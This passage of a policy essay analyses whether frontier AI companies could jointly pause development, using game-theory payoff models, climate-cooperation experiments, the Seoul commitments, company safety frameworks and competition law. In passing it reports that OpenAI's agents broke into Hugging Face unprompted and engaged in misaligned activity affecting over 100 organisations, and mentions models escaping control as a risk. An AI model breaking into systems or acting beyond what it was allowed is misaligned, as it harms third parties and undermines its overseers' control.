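His concession limits the total delay. Suppose the US is nine months ahead and both countries would otherwise advance equally fast. If American companies stop completely, China catches up in nine months. If they work at half speed, China catches up in 18 months, but the American companies make only nine months' progress in that time. Either way, the US can delay its models by nine months before it loses its lead.

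Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so democracies acting alone could barely gain one year of the "extra year or two" he hopes for. Any more time would have to come from slower progress in China or an agreement with it.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the few months' lead in research matters less than computing power, of which the US has about nine times as much as China. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. This lets it run more experiments at once, but research speed does not rise in proportion to computing power, so he estimates that its research is only about 1.9 times as fast. The US could therefore use some of its lead to work on safety and still match China's pace with a fraction of US computing power.

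The US could run far more AI than China even if their models were equally good. If the US had 9 units of computing power to China's 1, and each put 0.5 units into research, the US would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. These AI workers could strengthen the economy and defend against attacks.

Parrack also doubts that racing is always faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give companies time to protect their models from spies. Without that protection, China could steal the models and erase much of the American lead overnight.

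This reply depends on the US keeping its advantage in chips. Parrack considers whether export controls might fail and whether China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Strict export controls would therefore make a slowdown safer for the US, but they are contentious too. Parekh reports that Amodei and Huang have disagreed about China all year.

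Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what it means to lead. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination, which also depends on things such as factories, energy and allies. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the US would still control it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, hopes that Chinese developers will see the same danger and agree to slow down, but he has offered no evidence that they will.

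Much of the China argument is against a complete halt, which Amodei does not propose. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks halting and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. He regards pacing as different because a country can speed up or slow down as its security and resilience allow. But he says nobody has defined pacing, so opponents attack things its supporters do not want.

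### Whether safeguards are enough

Opponents can also say that losing an inability argument is not a reason to stop, because the developer has not found that its model is dangerous. If Google's doubts about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 had triggered a joint pause, work across the industry could have stopped for three months over a model that Google later cleared, though under a changed definition.

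Even if the capability is real, safeguards may stop people from using it for harm. The companies made this argument for the models they released with added protections in 2025. A pause would delay the benefits of such models and might add little safety if the protections already work.

When several companies lose the ability to argue that their models are incapable of serious harm at the same time, every company's safeguards have to hold, because an attacker can target the weakest. If four companies each have an independent 5% chance that someone defeats their safeguards, the chance that at least one fails is about 19%. Safeguards against misuse may also do little to stop a model from causing harm on its own. A filter can block a customer's question about a virus, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any customer asking them to.

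Amodei partly agrees with the opponents, since he would let a company with adequate safeguards carry on. They therefore disagree mainly about whether today's safeguards are adequate and who should decide.

### Objections to a pact and objections to a law

A law would meet some of these objections and make others stronger.

| Objection | Against a private pact | Against a law |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals should not form a cartel | Applies fully | Does not apply to public rules, though companies may lobby for rules that suit them |
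| The leaders' position would freeze | Applies, especially if the leaders write the terms | Applies if the law limits the rate of progress, less so if it sets a ceiling |
| Compliance costs favour large companies | Mostly does not apply, because companies outside the pact need not pay | Applies unless the law exempts smaller developers |
| Open-weight models would suffer | Applies weakly, because a pact cannot bind developers who stay out | Applies fully if developers must be able to withdraw their models |
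| China would catch up | Applies, but companies could quickly abandon the pact | Applies, and officials might be slower to lift the limits |
| Safeguards may be enough | Applies if a lost inability argument triggers a pause by itself | Applies if the law uses the same trigger |

Hanley and Rao's criticism therefore applies mainly to a private pact, while supporters of open-weight models have more to fear from a law. Sacks opposes both a waiver for a pact and an approval process set by law, so the only option left is for each company to slow down on its own.

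Trump's opposition is a bigger obstacle to a law than to a voluntary slowdown. He could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. The companies do not need his signature to slow down, but they would probably need his administration's help to get an antitrust waiver.

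## Whether losing the argument together changes the incentive to race

A voluntary slowdown lasts only while each company would rather keep to it than race ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help determine when that holds. It can also help test the claim that companies have more reason to stop when they lose their inability arguments together than when one company loses its argument alone.

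### A two-company example

Suppose two equally strong developers face a prisoner's dilemma in which each decides whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it wins customers from the other and gets 4, while the developer that paused gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Each developer gets more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, even though both would get 3 if they paused.

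Now suppose that each company that races imposes an expected harm D on both companies. Expected harm is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the company's loss if one occurs. When both race, each faces an expected harm of 2D.

| What the companies do | Payoffs without danger | Payoffs with expected harm D | Payoffs when D is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
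| One races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 − D for the racer, −D for the other | 2.5 for the racer, −1.5 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 − 2D each | −1 each |

If its rival pauses, a company gets 4 − D by racing and 3 by pausing, so it prefers to pause once D is above 1. If its rival races, it gets 2 − 2D by racing and −D by pausing, so it prefers to pause only once D is above 2. The outcome therefore depends on the size of D:

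- Below 1, racing is dominant, meaning that each company does better by racing whatever the other does.
- Between 1 and 2, each company does best by copying the other. Both pausing is stable and so is both racing, because neither company gains by changing course alone.
- Above 2, pausing is dominant.

Losing an inability argument raises D, because the company can no longer treat the probability of disaster as negligible. If each company would lose 50 in a disaster, D is 0.5 when the estimated probability is 1% and 1.5 when it is 3%.

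Suppose only Company A has lost its safety argument. If A races, it imposes an expected harm of 1.5 on each company, while B imposes only 0.5 by racing. If A pauses, B gets 3.5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If A races, B gets 0 by racing and −1.5 by pausing, so B races either way. A would pause if B did, but since B races, A gets 0 by racing and −0.5 by pausing. Both companies therefore race, and each gets 0.

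If B then loses its argument too, each company imposes a harm of 1.5 when it races. B now gets only 2.5 by racing alone, so it would rather pause if A does, and a joint pause becomes stable. This supports the case for joint restraint, because neither company would now race regardless of what the other does. But both racing is also stable, so the companies may still fail to agree on a pause, and if they do, each now ends up with −1 instead of 0.

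Which outcome the companies reach depends on what they expect of each other. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p − 1.5(1 − p) and racing is worth 2.5p − (1 − p), so pausing is the better choice only if p is above 50%. For any D between 1 and 2, pausing is better only if p is above 2 − D. A company therefore has to be more than 90% confident that its rival will pause when D is 1.1, but only more than 10% confident when D is 1.9.

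More rivals make this harder. Suppose there are three, they decide independently, and one defection undermines the pause as much as the single rival's did before. The company then needs a better than 50% chance that all three will pause. Since 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about 0.5, it has to think each rival is about 79% likely to pause.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, cautions that only the order of the payoffs in its tables matters. Here too, the order of the payoffs determines which outcomes are stable, but the 50% and 79% figures depend on their exact values.

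D also counts only the company's own losses. Suppose racing alone would earn a company $20 billion more than a joint pause, and a disaster would cost it $500 billion. D reaches 1 when racing carries a 4% chance of disaster. If the company would lose only $100 billion, the chance has to reach 20%, however many other people the disaster would hurt. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so beyond some point a worse disaster gives a purely profit-seeking company no more reason to stop. A company's leaders and staff may also care about other people's losses, which would raise D.

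### Close rivals

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described a general version of this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked with OpenAI. They defined cooperation as companies maintaining an acceptable investment in safety while still competing on research. They found that five things make cooperation more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, a large gain when everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that defects alone, and a large loss when everyone defects.

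When both companies lose their inability arguments and D rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the lone racer's payoff falls from 3.5 to 2.5, and the payoff when both race falls from 1 to −1. Both changes favour pausing. The company that pauses alone also does worse, getting −1.5 instead of −0.5, which favours racing. Overall, pausing becomes more attractive. At D = 0.5, a company does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will pause. At D = 1.5, it does better by pausing if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too.

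However, Askell and colleagues also expected cooperation to be harder when the frontrunners are close, because each has more to gain by defecting. This is a problem for joint restraint, since companies lose their safety arguments at the same time largely because they are close. If closeness raised the prize for racing alone from 4 to 5, the lone racer would get 3.5 when D is 1.5, more than the 3 from a joint pause. Racing would then be dominant again.

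They thought one-off games make cooperation look harder than it is, because real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that defects today can expect retaliation tomorrow. But they added that very rapid progress would make the race more like a one-off game. If AI is already speeding up its own development, as Amodei says, a company may doubt that it would have time to retaliate.

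### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

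A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2. A μ of 2 means teams can differ in capability by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

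| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The risk rises with knowledge because a leader that can see a close rival has a reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team, with full precautions at a lead of 1 or more. A leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Two teams that know neither team's capability cannot tell whether the race is close, and in this case neither thinks the small gain from cutting corners is worth the risk.

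If several companies announce within weeks that they can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, they also tell one another that the race is close. Judging by the model, such news could push the leader to cut its precautions. But the teams in the model choose only once and cannot agree to pause, so it leaves out the kind of agreement that a shared loss is supposed to make possible. Armstrong and colleagues thought such agreements could help, along with trust and joint projects that reduce enmity. In the model, with two teams and full information, halving enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23%.

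### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

Recent models differ on whether the threat of a shared disaster will make companies hold back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it will not. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive work), and the second to finish gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would harm both players equally, whichever of them caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. A larger potential catastrophe therefore does not deter the players, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy even though they expect to lose by deploying.

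The two-company example gives a similar result if a single racer causes the whole harm. A company whose rival is racing then gets 2 − D by racing and −D by pausing, so racing is better by 2 however large D is. Pausing can therefore never become dominant, though a joint pause is still stable when D is above 1. At a D of 1.5, a company would have to be more than 80% confident that its rival will pause, up from 50%, for pausing to be the better choice.

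Which version applies depends on the type of danger. Misuse is closer to Tan's case, since a second unsafe model adds little to the risk from the first, while models escaping control independently are closer to the original example. So companies may be less inclined to hold back when they all lose their safety arguments about biological weapons than when they all lose their arguments about controlling their own models.

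Tan also assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint is stable once the risk outweighs the first mover's advantage. The example has the same condition, since a developer gains 1 more by racing alone than by pausing with its rival, and the joint pause becomes stable when D is above 1. Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race either. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which is some evidence against that prediction, although the pause was brief.

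*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gets a result much like the example's from a more realistic model. Two companies can each move at any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed fraction of the maximum speed. Once the leading company's capability is ahead of safety, both companies face a constant threat of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk per unit of time is called the hazard.

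When the hazard is low, the companies race and no lasting joint slowdown is stable. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are stable. When the hazard is high, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not. The dividing lines are at hazards of (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed at which safety improves. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety improves at half the maximum speed, the dividing lines are at 0.5 and 1.

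In an example with those values and a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. That is only about 1.5% less, but a company that cares solely about profit will still race.

The model also suggests that a shared loss can come too late to stop the race. In the pacing equilibrium, two tied companies stop if they are a little ahead of safety but race on if they are far ahead. Existing AI models stay dangerous during a pause, so a company that is far ahead would lose growth and still face risk during the long wait for safety to catch up. Companies therefore have more reason to stop if they discover the danger soon after reaching it than if they discover it several AI models later.

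Hidden progress makes pacing harder at intermediate hazards. If safety improves at half the maximum speed of development, a company that can conceal its work for six weeks can gain a lead worth three weeks of full-speed development before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay. Their suggestion is consistent with Armstrong's 2013 model, in which companies cut precautions to stay ahead once they learn how capable their rivals are. Evaluators would reveal whether a rival has broken its side of the bargain, which makes breaking it less tempting.

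But their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), found that even that knowledge does not always help. In its model, a company that stops cannot start again, and each company suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. Better monitoring can at first make stopping less likely at these levels, because each company can wait to see its rival stop before stopping itself. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when monitoring is fast enough.

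The paper begins with two remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Hassabis said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they meant what they said, both men think D is above 1, since they would rather pause than race if everyone else paused. But a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to believe it would pause.

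### Experiments with an uncertain danger line

The payoff example assumes that both companies know D. A developer that has lost its inability argument knows much less, and experiments on climate cooperation show how such uncertainty affects people.

In 2008, Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, each student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they risked losing it all. Five of 10 groups reached the target when the chance of losing was 90%, one of 10 when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. A greater danger made people more willing to cooperate, as the payoff example would predict. But even at 90%, when the expected loss was far larger than a fair share of the cost, half the groups failed.

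Those students knew exactly how much they had to contribute. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when people do not know this. The experiment put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost a much larger sum. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

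| What the students knew | Chips needed | Loss per person if they fell short | Average chips bought | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and loss both known | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Target uncertain | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Target and loss both uncertain | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

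Cooperation collapsed when groups were uncertain about where the disaster would begin, but uncertainty about how bad it would be did no harm. Disaster was certain in 16 of the 20 groups that did not know that threshold, and at least 80% likely in the other four.

The payoffs explain why. If the target is known to be 150, a student whose group is one chip short can save €15 by spending €1. If the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200, the first 100 chips do nothing to reduce the risk. Each chip after that lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student, and pays each student another €0.05. A €1 chip therefore returns €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer.

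The uncertainty also made promises less reliable. When students knew the target, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, and the two groups that failed each did so because one member gave far less than promised. When students did not know the target, 75% to 82% gave less than they had pledged.

Companies differ from these students, who bought their chips once and for small sums. Companies compete for customers, so one that holds back may lose business to a rival on top of what it gives up by holding back. But there are only a few companies, their leaders know one another, and they can watch what the others do over months.

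*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game closer to an AI race. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, and unsafe development always brings the larger immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The winner may then suffer a setback, which is more likely the more often it chose unsafe development. Leading language models played more extreme strategies than people did, so researchers should be careful about using models as substitutes for human players. Only the winner can suffer the setback, so the game does not test how companies respond to a disaster that would hurt all of them.

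A developer that has lost its inability argument faces both kinds of uncertainty that Barrett and Dannenberg tested. It does not know how much harm its model could do, though uncertainty of this kind did not affect the students' cooperation. It also does not know how much more capable its models can become before serious harm is possible, and this kind of uncertainty stopped the students cooperating. So the companies could all become worried at the same time and still each conclude that one more model will probably be fine.

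An agreed ceiling on capability would set a definite limit, but a company that went slightly over it need not suffer terrible consequences. Barrett and Dannenberg make a similar point about climate talks, where negotiators wanted the danger line to be based on science because a line chosen by politicians would not be credible.

Better tests might help if they were precise enough. A follow-up study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), tested how small the uncertainty must be for groups to cooperate. Every group still failed when the range for the target was narrowed from 100–200 chips to 140–160. At 145–155, 4 of 10 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 10 when they knew the exact target.

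Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of giving people better information partway through, as a new safety test might. In their study, 240 people played a version of Milinski's game in which most groups knew at first only that the target was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups got a warning that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Of the groups that started out uncertain, 3 of 10 raised $120, the average target, without a warning, compared with 4 of 10 with the wide warning and 7 of 10 with the narrow one. With so few groups, even the larger difference could be due to chance. Of the groups that knew from the start that the target was $120, 9 of 10 reached it.

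A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability is more like the wide warning than the narrow one, because it doesn't indicate how close the danger is. Even with the narrow warning, only 2 of the 10 groups raised enough to be certain of avoiding the loss. They could have done so if each member had given $22 of their $40.

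## The Seoul pledge to halt and what company policies now say

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, most students gave less than they had pledged when nobody knew where the danger began. Frontier developers have also made a pledge about an uncertain danger line. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they promised not to develop or release a model that they could not make safe enough. The promise did not depend on what rivals did. Read literally, it would require several developers whose safety arguments failed at the same time to all stop, even without an agreement to stop together. The companies' own policies are looser than this pledge.

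### What the companies signed

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu.ai. By February 2025 the total had reached 20, according to the UK government's page on the commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) names three Chinese signatories, and DeepSeek is not among them.

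In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Companies would set these thresholds with advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", and explain their choices. They would continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged the remaining risk to be below the thresholds, and they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk that far.

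Under this promise, a company that loses its inability argument, for example because its model might help someone make a biological weapon, can carry on if its safeguards keep the risk low enough. It must halt if the safeguards argument fails as well.

In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt but said that regulation would "obviously have to" accompany it. The pledge needs this support because it lets each company set its own thresholds, so two developers with equally dangerous models can reach opposite conclusions and both keep their word. A company may also define its threshold by estimated risk, which allows it to count only the risk its model adds to that from other companies' models.

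Under the pledge, each company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold, and it has to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". Breaking the pledge carries no penalty. The text also leaves out what should happen if several signatories fail at the same time, such as whether they must tell one another or whether one may restart because another has. Its definition of frontier AI covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leader could argue that the pledge does not apply to its model.

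Some of this has since become law. California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. But such a law also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, since a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

### Whether the companies complied

The promise to publish a framework was the easiest to check. Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

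In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. A company that copied the best practice of every other would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The researchers drew on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores for such new policies are not very surprising. Their more damaging conclusion is that vague wording often makes it hard to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept a commitment.

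These scores measure what companies promised, and there is much less evidence about what they did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) finds that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and argues for outside reviews. Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission them. Anthropic's roughly annual reviews cover whether it followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

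Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance in 2024, after the first year of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The missing techniques are still worrying, because an inability argument depends on testers having tried hard to make the model succeed.

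### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has safeguards for the development stage. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. An internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder.

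The same version deals with competitors. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote when it announced the changes in April 2025. It would first have to meet four conditions:

1. Rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed.
2. Publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
3. Assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
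4. Keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark and others criticized the clause at the time. OpenAI judges whether it has met the conditions, and the third gets easier to meet as rivals behave worse, because one more unsafe model then adds less to the total risk. The fourth compares OpenAI's safeguards with its rival's, so it sets no minimum if the rival's are very poor. The requirement to acknowledge the change publicly is more useful, because OpenAI would break its own policy if it lowered its standard quietly.

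OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). Two weeks later it was still using the existing framework to class Astra as Critical (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which would apply the test well before release. But OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on the rules.

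OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act. A competitor's carelessness does not reduce those duties, so the adjustment clause can only weaken protections that go beyond the law.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* originally compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if protections were insufficient. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version, which it has since revised, added that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That is broader than OpenAI's clause, because it does not require a rival to have released anything.

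In its framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical level if it could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that level only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. If a rival already offered a model that could do the same thing, Meta could argue that its own model no longer met this condition.

xAI's August 2025 framework relies heavily on tests of behaviour, such as how often a model answers dangerous requests. xAI said it would temporarily shut down a running system if leaving it on would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. This is an emergency measure, and it does not commit xAI to stop training.

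### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic once had the clearest duty to halt. In its first policy, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

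The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its plans and recommendations differ most for models that could automate AI research. For these models, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including users backed by the most capable states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to research better security, monitor its internal AI development, test its models' alignment and publish the results. It could do all of this without meeting the recommendation.

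Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

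This is a good argument against pausing alone while reckless rivals continue. But Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, and since 2024 its policy had allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead without adequate ones. It could have kept the duty to halt and relied on that exception, but it gave up the duty even for cases in which its rivals might have been willing to stop too.

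Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He also asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. The revision was still one of the main complaints when the Center for AI Safety organised its statement against the company in November.

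It is less clear whether Anthropic also broke the Seoul pledge. The pledge allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. But the signatories also promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and Anthropic's new policy has no equally unconditional rule.

Anthropic's policy includes two conditional duties to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors with similar models can make such arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither duty applies when rivals are close and at least one of them cannot make a strong argument, which would normally be the case if several developers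 lost their safety arguments together.

Both duties also apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, defines these as models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the rate of AI progress. A model that was dangerous only because it could help with biological weapons would not qualify, but Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against those weapons whatever its rivals do.

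Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a safety official, normally decide whether to proceed. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals already pose similar risks, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic must then publish how its capabilities and protections compare with its competitors'. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if that model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. Under these rules, outsiders could see if Anthropic lowered its standard, but the company could still lower it.

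Anthropic remains free to pause, and its policy has said so explicitly since April. The current version adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its duties do not cover. In November, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The same month, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A company could still believe that AI in general can be built safely even if it had no good safety argument for its latest model.

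| Developer and version | Duty to halt | Who decides | What a rival's actions can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Only for highly capable models, if Anthropic leads or all its rivals have strong safety arguments | Chief executive and safety official, sometimes with the board and trust | A close rival without a strong safety argument removes the duty |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (being rewritten) | Yes, at the Critical level until safeguards are ready | Management, after advice from an internal group | OpenAI may lower its requirements under four conditions |
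| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (since revised) | Release requires approval of a safety case | Internal governance bodies | Google may not adopt protections that others do not adopt |
| Meta, February 2025 | Yes, at the critical level if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Senior leaders | A similar rival model may mean that Meta's is not uniquely dangerous |
| xAI, August 2025 | Temporary shutdown of a running system in an emergency | xAI's own staff | Thresholds are mostly test scores, which do not depend on rivals |

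### How everyone could lower their standards

Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, have equally capable models that could help people hack into power stations. A, B and C each block 99% of dangerous requests. A has OpenAI's adjustment clause, B has Anthropic's policy, and C has Google DeepMind's 2025 clause. D, which has no policy, then releases a model that blocks only 90%.

A confirms what D has done, announces an adjustment and lowers its own block rate to 92%. It argues that this adds little risk because hackers can already use D's model. B has no duty to delay, since Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. B releases a new model with filters that block 95% and publishes its reasons. C sees that nobody else still blocks 99%, so it settles for 93%.

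The share of dangerous requests that get through has risen from 1% to between 5% and 10%, depending on the company. A, B and C have all followed their policies. A's third condition should have been the strongest obstacle, but A assessed only its own change, before B and C made theirs. If the danger were biological weapons, weakening B's filters would have broken Anthropic's promise to maintain them.

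This can happen without a reckless outsider. If all four companies lose their inability arguments at the same time and none has good safeguards ready, the first to release anyway gives the others the same excuse that D did.

### How conditional promises could support a joint halt

Companies could use conditions to raise standards instead. Anthropic's policy already has one such clause. If a rival introduces a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. OpenAI's clause lets it respond to a rival with weaker protections but does not require it to match a rival with stronger ones.

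If developers A, B and C each promise to halt only when the other two have halted, all three can keep their promises by waiting for one another indefinitely. They could avoid this by wording the promise differently, so that each agrees to halt within, say, seven days of an agreed event, provided the other two have signed the same promise. The event might be two of them reporting that they cannot show their safeguards are sufficient for a particular capability. Once all three had signed, none could justify waiting for another to halt first. The Paris climate agreement used a similar condition, taking effect only after at least 55 countries responsible for at least 55% of emissions had joined.

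The companies would also have to choose whose signatures they need. Anthropic's second duty requires strong evidence about all its relevant competitors. If there are four, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence for each, the duty has only about a 41% chance of applying. Requiring evidence for just three raises that chance to about 51%, but leaves the fourth free to continue.

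Existing policies would need new clauses to do this. Anthropic's second duty applies when rivals have strong safety arguments, and it is unclear whether that duty covers rivals that have halted because they have none. OpenAI's adjustment clause covers a rival's release but not a rival's halt. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic plans to publish a framework for governing the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it has not. The framework is meant to give policymakers options, so it would not by itself commit Anthropic to halt when its rivals do.

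## Whether competition law allows a joint pause

If three developers each sign a promise to halt when the other two do, they have made a contract to supply less than they otherwise would. US antitrust law is especially strict about such contracts between rivals. It is less clear how much cooperation between developers the law prohibits, and how much they avoid only because they fear a lawsuit.

### What section 1 forbids

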